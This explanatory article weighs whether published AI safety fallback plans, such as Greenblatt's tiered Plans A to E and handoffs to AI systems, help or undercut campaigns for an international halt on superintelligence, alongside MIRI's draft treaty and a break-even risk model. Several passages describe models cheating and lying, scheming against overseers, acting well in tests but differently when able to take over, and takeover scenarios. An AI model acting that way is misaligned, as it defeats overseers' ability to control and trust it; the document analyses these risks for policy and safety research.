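# Do AI safety fallback plans help or hinder campaigns for an international halt?

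## What do halt campaigns demand, and what is a fallback plan?

Some people who fear that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe campaign for an international halt to its development. Others write fallback plans for lowering the risk in case development continues. They disagree about whether publishing such plans reduces support for a halt or protects people if a halt never happens.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within about a decade. Both groups worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Mild cases already occur in current models, some of which exploit loopholes to score well on a task without doing it, and some of which lie to their users. Both groups fear the same fault in a system that people can no longer switch off.

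A *halt* is an internationally enforced stop to developing more capable general AI, lasting until the parties judge it safe to resume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

A *slowdown* is an agreed and enforced limit on the pace of AI development that still allows capabilities to advance. Team Human asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements" in the pledge on its petition site, *#TeamHuman*, which popular video creators promote.

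A *fallback plan* is a plan to lower the risk of catastrophe if no halt happens. Under such a plan, a company six months ahead of its rivals might spend that *lead time* testing its models for hidden goals and securing them against theft before it trains anything stronger.

Halt advocates disagree about how much a slowdown would help. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping for only five years might cut the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough. How much a delay would help depends largely on how long it would take to learn to align a superintelligence, which nobody knows.

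### Why halt advocates want development to stop

The case for a halt starts with how developers make AI systems. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can reliably read a goal out of them or write one in. Developers have not managed to stop today's models from cheating, lying or giving in to users who talk them out of their safety rules, and Scher and colleagues regard these as far easier problems than aligning a superintelligence. Developers might get only one attempt at that, because a system that can disempower humanity can also prevent people from correcting it. They may also have little time to notice trouble, since Scher and colleagues expect that once AI does AI research, substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years. One country cannot solve the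 problem by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt in the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They argue that readers need not share their pessimism, because even a 10% chance of extinction is far above what any society tolerates from nuclear power or other dangerous industries.

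### From a six-month pause to a ban

The first widely noticed demand came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Within days of the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that it asked for too little and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a treaty to enforce it.

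MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and from about 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that their latest research programme had largely failed. In 2023 they put policy and public communication ahead of research and made an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI their policy goal. They had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the extinction argument more seriously than they expected (Yudkowsky's essay was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week).

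They still thought success very unlikely, but less unlikely than with any other plan they knew. One colleague publicly disagreed, saying that research remained what MIRI did best. MIRI also said that governments unwilling to accept a moratorium should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down dangerous projects later. So the best-known halt organisation had a second-best policy too, although an off switch prepares for a halt and does little to make continued development safer.

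In October 2025 the demand became a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The current number of signatures is uncertain. The statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list of open letters on the institute's main site gives 134,015. Neither count is dated, and the lower one may be older.

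A ban on superintelligence does not necessarily halt AI development. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator thezvi read the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On that reading, a company could keep improving its models until it came near the point where the next step carried such a chance. MIRI's draft is based on the assumption that nobody knows where that point is, so it forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence as well as the final step.

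The campaigns of 2026 fall at different points between these positions. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely. ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti founded, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues, including for defence. Miotti rejects a global regulator and proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use their hold over the chip supply to keep others from building it.

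Both approaches have reached legislatures. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fear of systems escaping human control. Alex Sobel MP introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

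The American bill would ban superintelligence and go further by stopping all work on models above 10²⁵ training operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both the House and Senate versions went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

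Signature totals are a poor guide to support for a halt. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader text on keeping people in charge of AI, and Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* reported that it had more than one million signatures. But its principles include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps that the goal was to redirect AI development, not to stop it. Someone who signed it may want a halt or something much milder.

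### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 spells out what a halt would involve. Its main instrument is a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The treaty limits compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, though the drafters would have preferred to limit those abilities directly.

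Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can recall the many models that are free to download, but governments can still prevent large modifications to them.

AI developers had already trained models above this ceiling when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models exceeded the ceiling. The proposal would let people keep using them. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its parties already had, which forced them to scrap ships.

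A ceiling on training achieves little if developers can train in secret, so the draft limits unmonitored chips too. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous verification. The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. At full speed 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters get there much faster, and the drafters would have governments find those first:

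| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

(The draft is not quite consistent on this. Its fifth article gives governments 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared facilities, while the appendix behind these deadlines allows two years for the smallest.)

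Limits on chips and training would become less effective if research continued. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce what takes 10²⁴ today, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. It also forbids funding, teaching or publishing the work it bans outright. Medical diagnosis and other narrow applications stay legal.

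Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think restrictions on AI research could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to work. As a precedent, they cite the American rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. This precedent is weaker than it looks because the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

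The United States and China would be mainly responsible for verification. They would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under it would track chips and run inspections. Any training run in the monitored band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Each country would also keep watching the other with its own intelligence services. The parties could use sanctions against a state or company that kept pursuing superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities.

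MIRI does not expect governments to sign the agreement immediately. The draft sketches a staged route, which it calls hypothetical. The United States and China would begin with research on verification and a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits, test the inspection methods and put the full agreement into force only after these steps. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests that a near miss or a surge of public feeling might speed up the process.

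The halt has no end date, and the drafters think it could last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by itself.

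### Who writes fallback plans, and why

Most people who write fallback plans are AI safety researchers who share much of the halt advocates' fear. Some write *tiered plans*, which rank courses of action from best to worst and match each to a level of *political will*, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ranks his Plans A to E this way. *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown under a cap on capabilities over a full shutdown. These writers all expect that a halt may be refused, come late or fail.

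Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, concede that the political will for it does not exist. The British government's answer to Sobel's bill and the Trump administration's policy both support their assessment. The Standard describes the Trump administration's policy as ruling out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

A later halt would require more monitoring. Chips spread to more places each year, and once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors will have to monitor how people use existing models as well as what they train. The drafters warn that such monitoring might become impossible. Their design relies on a judgement from August 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously have the ability to do AI research by themselves.

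Even a timely halt could break down if a government ran a secret project or a country never joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea withdrew to build its own. The agreement's drafters consider even one superintelligence built outside it comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

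The two groups draw different conclusions from these shared premises. Fallback plans commonly have early AI systems do the alignment research, under close watch in case they are themselves misaligned. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but still call it "an irresponsible gamble". Someone writing a fallback plan can agree with that description and still argue that, without a halt, companies will take the gamble anyway, so somebody should work out beforehand how to improve the odds.

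Halt advocates object that fallback plans compete with a halt for the limited time and money of researchers and donors. They also argue that a respected list of options gives a minister a reason to choose a less demanding measure instead of a halt. People who write fallback plans answer that the plans are insurance in case a halt fails, and that not writing them wouldn't make that failure less likely.

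## How do tiered plans rank a slowdown and its fallbacks?

A campaign for a halt can fail in several ways. The United States and China might refuse to stop but agree to go slowly. The United States might act alone to keep ahead of foreign rivals, or governments might do nothing and leave the decisions to the leading company. The people working on safety would have different powers and amounts of time in each case. A team with ten years should take on long research programmes that would be no help to a team with three months, which has time for only a few simple checks.

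Tiered plans cover several levels of political will because nobody knows in advance how much there will be. Planners usually describe a level by the lead time it provides, since safety researchers will need time more than anything else.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked five plans by how much political will they need. (Plan E, which the title leaves out, describes what happens when almost nobody tries.)

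Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for developers to invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly, under control, from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Plan A is a slowdown, and none of the five plans is a halt.

In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years without an international deal and uses it for a concentrated safety effort. A country can gain such a lead by speeding up its own work or by holding others back. *AI 2040* uses similar letters for its own options. According to thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, its Plan B takes the second, more aggressive approach and has the United States try to sabotage other countries' projects to gain time.

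Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. That is probably too short for people to do all the research themselves, so the company aims for a quick and possibly "janky" *handoff*, in which it entrusts the remaining safety work to its AI systems.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes in more detail how a developer might use its lead. As its models get stronger, the developer has to guard against scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers, while getting as much useful safety work out of the models as it can. Then it pauses, using most of its lead before handing over to its AI systems. It keeps some in reserve because those systems will also need time to proceed safely. If a company six months ahead paused for all six, its rivals would catch up just as it handed over, leaving its AI systems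 to compete without a lead.

Plan D is for a company that mostly does not care about safety. A small team inside it has a little computing power and tries to get safety research out of the AI systems and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Greenblatt's colleague Shlegeris (2025) had already considered such a team in *Ten people on the inside*. The team's measures would have to use few resources and cause other staff almost no inconvenience, or the company would reverse them. It could collect evidence of danger, install some safeguards and do alignment research. Shlegeris thinks even a group this small could reduce the risk substantially. He wants researchers outside the companies to develop techniques that such a team could use with few resources.

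Under Plan E, the company has hardly anyone to carry out a safety plan, so the remaining task is to increase political will, which halt campaigners already do. Even if they fail to win a halt, they may move the world from Plan E to Plan D or C by persuading a company's leaders to take misalignment seriously.

Greenblatt also estimates the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. An AI-generated abstract of his post puts it at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but omits the figures for Plans B, C and D and does not give the probability of each plan coming about. These are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. He appears to think political will makes a large difference, since his estimate for Plan E is more than ten times his estimate for Plan A. Even the 7% is not far below the 10% chance of extinction that MIRI's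 drafters call intolerable, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, though someone who saw only those two numbers might expect him to recommend that everyone work on Plan A. He also stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

### The halt advocates' own scenarios

Halt advocates at MIRI had mapped the alternatives a few months earlier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI and listed about 400 research questions about them. They endorse only the one that leads to a halt and call the other three "reckless and dangerous". They rated each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe:

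| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the two researchers' own assessments of the scenarios as described, not weighted by how likely each one is.

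A halt can succeed only if enough countries agree to it and inspectors have a workable way to enforce it, and Barnett and Scher assume both are possible. They think persuading decision-makers is the hardest part, so they first asked for the off switch, which governments could build before they agreed to a halt. They also asked how far governments should press it at different levels of political will and what a minimal version would look like, so their preferred scenario has tiers of its own. The minimal version might work only inside the United States.

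In the US national project, the American government takes increasing control of domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence before its rivals, hoping to use it to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, any of which would defeat the project:

- The United States loses its lead.
- Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
- A rival starts a war or sabotages the project.
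- AI progress runs into limits of hardware or software.
- The AI turns out to be misaligned.
- The AI does not give the United States a decisive advantage.
- Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government cannot bring itself to use it at all.

In the light-touch scenario, private companies develop AI and governments mostly leave them alone, much as in 2025. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can last once AI affects national security. They can imagine it ending well if one country gains enough power to control all AI development, if defensive technology stays ahead of attackers, or if the great powers monitor each other while slowly building stronger systems. But they think each of these endings requires alignment to be relatively easy.

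Under the threat of sabotage, great powers hold back because their rivals would otherwise disrupt their training runs or destroy their data centres. Each side has to see what its rival is building and be able to stop the project before the rival gains a decisive lead. AI companies would need security that stops terrorists but not rival governments. Even if deterrence worked, economic incentives might lead both sides to rush and build a misaligned superintelligence.

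These scenarios only partly match Greenblatt's plans. Plan B looks like a version of the national project, and Plans C, D and E could all happen in a light-touch world. Plan A is harder to place, but it most resembles the light-touch ending in which the United States and China build stronger systems under mutual monitoring. Barnett and Scher raise the serious objection that scientists cannot reliably tell an aligned system from a misaligned one, so an agreement cannot yet forbid misaligned systems while letting capabilities advance. They conclude that such an agreement is currently impossible, whereas Greenblatt gives Plan A the lowest risk of his five plans.

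Barnett and Scher nevertheless do some fallback planning themselves. They look for ways to make a national project "marginally safer", such as preparing safety research for AI systems to do as soon as they are able. They also look for ways to get from each dangerous scenario to a halt. For example, a national project might leave fewer developers to stop, and its leaders might realise how dangerous it was and turn to enforcing a halt. Two countries that deter each other by threatening sabotage might agree to inspections, and enough inspections would give them something close to an off switch.

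Some of this work is useful in any scenario. Protecting model weights from theft helps a national project keep its lead, and helps governments enforce a halt by preventing thieves from continuing to develop a stolen model.

### Covering many scenarios before one in depth

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), Michael Dickens argues generally for having more than one plan. A "depth-first" plan is a single path to safe superintelligence in which every step depends on the one before. If any step rests on a false assumption, the whole plan fails. A "breadth-first" plan includes several courses of action that depend on different assumptions, so some can fail while others still work.

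His example of a mostly depth-first plan is the one Google published in April 2025, which he thought was the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions it depends on. AI has to improve at a fairly predictable pace, leaving enough time to find safeguards once new abilities appear. Somebody has to know what level of ability is dangerous, and tests have to detect it. Google plans to use AI to help solve alignment, so it needs a system strong enough to do the work but not strong enough to threaten humanity, and alignment has to be the kind of problem such a system can solve. Google also has to make that system trustworthy or find a way to manage without trusting it. Finally, Google has to devote enough of its computing power to alignment even when other uses would be more profitable.

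Dickens gives no probabilities, but the longer the list of conditions, the less likely they are all to hold. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Adding alternative safeguards, by contrast, raises the chance that at least one works. If three independent safeguards each had a 50% chance of working, at least one would work 87.5% of the time.

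Tiered plans have some of this breadth, but less than the number of tiers suggests. Plans C and D both end in a handoff to AI systems, so both fail if nobody can make those systems trustworthy in time. Dickens also wants safeguards that operate together and make up for each other's failures, whereas Greenblatt's tiers are alternatives. Research that is useful only with ten years of lead time may be wasted if a company has three months.

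A ranking by political will can also leave out technical surprises. A company might prepare carefully for Plan C and then find that its next model is far more capable than expected. Dickens wants companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also wants governments to require companies to plan for a list of possible futures, including different speeds of AI progress.

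Dickens calls Barnett and Scher's report the broadest plan anyone has published. As he reads it, the halt depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding, though he notes that the report does not put it quite that way. Counting conditions can mislead, because a halt depends on the great powers agreeing, and that one condition might be less likely to hold than all eight of Google's conditions together. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the chance of all the conditions holding at once is what matters, and he uses their number only as a rough guide.

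### What does it mean to put a slowdown first?

A reader can take a ranking as an order of preference, a forecast, or a guide to where people should work. Much of the dispute over fallback plans comes from mixing these up.

Greenblatt puts a slowdown first because he thinks it would be safest, though he does not expect it to happen. In a comment on *AI 2040* that thezvi quotes, he wrote that its Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. He advises people to put most of their effort into Plans C and D.

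These positions are consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 40% chance of ending up in Plan D. Using Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the total risk by 0.68 points. Safety researchers would achieve the same by cutting the risk within Plan D by 1.7 points, because 40% of 1.7 is 0.68. If they can do that more easily than they can persuade governments to cooperate, they should work on Plan D even though they would much rather live under Plan A.

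Barnett and Scher use the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. They say they focus on a halt because of how likely each scenario is and how much good their work could do in it. They see some useful work in the other scenarios but do not expect it to reduce the risk substantially. In terms of the example, they doubt that researchers could find the 1.7 points, but Shlegeris thinks that ten people in a careless company could make a real difference. They disagree about how much safety work can achieve in a rush, and agreeing on the best outcome would not settle that.

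AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement explains that Plan A got its name because it is a recommendation, not a prediction, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) made the same distinction in summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

Many readers were still confused. In the scenario, governments carry out the plan, so it includes some events because the authors want them to happen and others because they seem realistic. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, called it an optimistic forecast and said it was hard to tell which parts people should aim for. In reply, Thomas Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

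The order of preference is less firm than the plans' letters suggest. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, one of *AI 2040*'s authors told a reader who wanted tougher restrictions that Plan S, the full shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A".

One of the *AI 2040* authors mentioned in another discussion that the accompanying alignment roadmap is written from the perspective of Plan C, a lower tier, and assumes much less lead time than Plan A would provide. There is a practical case for this, since a method that works in a few months should still be useful to people who turn out to have ten years. A halt advocate could fairly reply that the authors campaign for Plan A while preparing in detail for Plan C.

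Most people will never see that roadmap. thezvi expects them to reduce *AI 2040* to a few points, chiefly that the world should slow AI down, make a deal with China and monitor the main sources of computing power. None of the points he lists is about the fallbacks. If he is right, the public will mostly hear a call for a slowdown, and the fallbacks will matter most to the researchers, donors and officials who read further.

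## When does a fallback plan lower total risk, and when does it raise it?

A fallback plan should make a world without a halt less dangerous, but it may also make a halt less likely if officials or donors settle for the fallback. Publishing the plan raises the total risk of catastrophe only if the second effect outweighs the first.

### A break-even model

The model below is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. It sorts the future into worlds with a halt and worlds without one, and it uses five quantities:

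- h is the chance of a halt if nobody publishes a fallback plan.
- d is how much of that chance the plan costs. If the plan reduces the chance from 10% to 8%, d is 2 percentage points.
- rH is the risk of catastrophe with a halt.
- r0 is the risk with neither a halt nor a fallback.
- r1 is the risk with a fallback but no halt.

Without the plan, total risk is h × rH + (1 − h) × r0. With the plan, it is (h − d) × rH + (1 − h + d) × r1. Subtracting the second from the first gives the plan's net benefit:

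(1 − h)(r0 − r1) − d(r1 − rH)

The first part is the good the plan does in worlds that would have had no halt anyway. The second part is the harm it does by turning some worlds with a halt into worlds without one. The plan breaks even when the two parts are equal, which happens at a loss of

d* = (1 − h)(r0 − r1) / (r1 − rH)

Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of happening and would leave a 7% risk of catastrophe. Without a halt, the risk is 45%, and a fallback plan lowers it to 35%. If the plan doesn't affect the chance of a halt, it lowers total risk by 9 percentage points (0.9 × 10). Each point it takes off the chance of a halt adds back 0.28 points of risk, because the risk is 35% without a halt and 7% with one. The chance of a halt would have to fall by more than about 32 points (9 / 0.28) for the plan to raise total risk, which is impossible when it starts at 10%. Even if the plan eliminated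 any chance of a halt, total risk would fall from 41.2% to 35%.

Now suppose that the risk without a halt is 98%, that the fallback lowers it only to 97%, and that a halt would leave a 20% risk. If the plan doesn't affect the chance of a halt, it lowers total risk by 0.9 points. Each point it takes off that chance adds 0.77 points of risk, so the plan raises total risk if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 1.2 points. If it lowered that chance by two points, total risk would be 90.8%, compared with 90.2% without the plan.

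Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Case | h | rH | r0 | r1 | Break-even loss (points) | Could the plan do net harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10% | 7% | 45% | 35% | 32 | no |
| First case, likelier halt | 50% | 7% | 45% | 35% | 18 | yes |
| Second case | 10% | 20% | 98% | 97% | 1.2 | yes |
| Second case, safer halt | 10% | 7% | 98% | 97% | 1.0 | yes |
| Second case, better fallback | 10% | 20% | 98% | 88% | 13 | no |
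| Second case, less likely halt | 1% | 20% | 98% | 97% | 1.3 | no |

The dispute is therefore largely about how well fallbacks work. If a fallback could cut the risk by ten percentage points, publishing it would be safe even in the very dangerous world of the second case. The chance of a halt matters too, because someone who put it at 50% would have to worry about losing the halt even with a good fallback, while someone who put it at 1% would have almost nothing to lose. But few people in this dispute, even at MIRI, think a halt is likely.

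People who are unsure which case is right should lean towards the first, because the fallback does so much more good if it works that even a small chance of its working raises the break-even loss considerably. Someone who gives the two cases equal weight gets a break-even loss of 9.4 points, nearly the whole chance of a halt. Someone who gives the first case only a one-in-five chance still gets almost 4 points, three times the figure for a convinced pessimist.

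The loss d can also be negative, meaning the plan makes a halt more likely. In the second case, a plan that raised the chance of a halt by two points would cut total risk by 2.4 points, about 1.5 of them from the likelier halt. A pessimist should therefore judge a fallback plan mainly by its effect on the chance of a halt.

Someone can support a halt without accepting the second case. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes, some people would back an indefinite moratorium at a risk as low as one in ten. Suppose such a person thinks a fallback would lower a 10% risk to 8% and a halt would lower it to 2%. If a halt has a 10% chance, the break-even loss is 30 percentage points. The fallback can reduce that chance by at most 10 points, so by this person's estimates it cannot raise total risk.

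### Why the same work can be worth ten points or one

The fallbacks in the two cases are more alike than they seem when their effects are measured in odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 98% risk means odds of 49 to 1. Lowering that risk to 97% cuts the odds by about a third, to about 32 to 1, and lowering a 45% risk to 35% cuts them by about the same proportion. Two people could therefore agree on how much a piece of safety work improves the odds and still disagree tenfold on how many percentage points it takes off the risk.

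In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue about computer security, Yudkowsky argues that good advice barely helps a project that is almost certain to fail. An investor asks a security expert to help a badly run project, hoping to raise its chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that the odds against it are more like 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She thinks it could make sense to look for ways to raise a project's chance from 15% to 30% or even 80%.

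He later applied the idea to AI. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises him as saying people should maximise the log odds of humanity's survival. On that scale the two fallbacks are equally good. But a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe should count percentage points, by which the first fallback is worth ten times as much as the second.

### Do fallbacks work?

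Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that modest effort would help. He offered what he called a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little if partly successful and a lot if fully successful, even when people neglect the others. He contrasted this with a plan, which people need when they will almost certainly fail unless several unlikely things go right.

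He had four such measures: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. A voluntary standard full of loopholes might still push companies to invest in alignment, because breaking it would bring bad publicity and upset their staff, and governments might later copy it into law. Imperfect security might make stealing a model take months. A careful company with a lead of several months could have its AI systems do a great deal of alignment research. (Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic and owned shares in it and in OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the AI company in particular.)

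In *Success without dignity*, also from 2023, he argued that people had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grew. He thought things could go many different ways, and that this put the world in the range "where marginal effort is most valuable". This fits the arithmetic, because the same improvement in the odds lowers the risk by the most percentage points when the risk is near 50%. His playbook gives reasons to think that r1 is lower than r0, but he did not estimate how many points any of his measures would take off the risk.

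A middling estimate of the risk does not guarantee that effort helps. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) makes this point about humanity's chances of a great future, and it also applies to catastrophe. A person might put the risk at 45% because they see a 45% chance that alignment is practically impossible and a 55% chance that it is easy enough that nobody needs a fallback. For that person, r0 equals r1, and the fallback achieves nothing.

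MIRI thinks alignment is close to impossible with present methods. In *The Problem*, a 2025 essay, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They expect that many of the important problems with a superintelligence won't appear in weaker, safer systems, so developers couldn't practise solving them there.

MIRI expects even a well-funded crash programme to fail, because very few people can tell a sound solution from a fatal one. The programme's organisers would have to pick those people out from many others with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. The work might take several generations of researchers.

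The essay also rejects plans to have misaligned AI systems do the alignment research. Online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes and criticises, gives one reason: solving alignment seems to require understanding much more about intelligence and how to build it. An AI system with that understanding would already be dangerous, and researchers could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

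### Shlegeris's reply to MIRI

In the discussion below the essay, Shlegeris agreed that the danger was very large, putting the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. But he objected that MIRI's argument moved too quickly from AI as capable as people to AI far beyond them. If there were several years between the two, researchers could study misalignment in the weaker systems, test remedies, and use those systems for safety research under close control. He thought a three-year gap would make a takeover about a third as likely. Asked how long a gap he expected, he gave a median of around 18 months, which he called more of a "vibe" than a precise position.

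Not all of that difference is due to the fallback plan. A longer gap would help somewhat even if nobody had prepared for it, because companies would fix some problems for commercial reasons and the danger would be more obvious to everyone. That lowers r0 as well as r1. The value of a fallback plan is what it adds to the work people would have done in those months anyway.

Yudkowsky answered that a slower pace does not remove the basic difficulty. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However long its owners spend with the harmless baby, they have to control the adult correctly the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. He imagined two dozen things changing between the safe stage and the deadly one. Careful researchers might see early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, leaving six surprises. In his example, everyone would die if a third of the researchers'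 solutions then failed.

Another participant compared the problem to a satellite that engineers can test only in one mode but must launch in another, with different software in each. A capable AI system might likewise behave well in every test but differently once it had a real chance to take over.

Shlegeris agreed that some risk would remain, but he denied that the dragon comparison made failure likely. People can build a machine in America and expect it to work in Australia, he argued, even though the two places differ in many ways. He asked what exactly would change. He also separated two thresholds that he thought Yudkowsky had treated as one: the level of ability at which AI systems start wanting to take over, and the level at which they could succeed. If they want to take over long before they could succeed, researchers can study that desire in systems too weak to do much harm. If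 the desire comes much later, researchers will have very capable systems that are not working against them and can help with alignment.

He called these arguments plausible but not very robust. They are weakest if the two thresholds are close together, which is more likely if AI improves fast. A fallback would then have little time to work.

Another objection to Yudkowsky's example was that losing a third of the solutions need not be fatal if the solutions back each other up, as several monitors for scheming might. Like Dickens's independent safeguards, such backups help only where they fail for different reasons. They do not help if each of the six surprises needs its own solution.

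### What AI systems could add

Greenblatt defended the fallbacks in the same discussion with a rough calculation. He assumed a company has AI systems that outdo top human experts at safety research and sincerely try to do it well. He guessed they might run at 50 times human speed and do about three million person-years of work a year. If the company put a fifth of that into alignment, the systems would do as much in two months as 10,000 top experts could in about eight years, and as much in six months as those experts could in 25 years. He thought things would probably go well from there unless AI progress was extremely fast or alignment research needed a lot of computing power.

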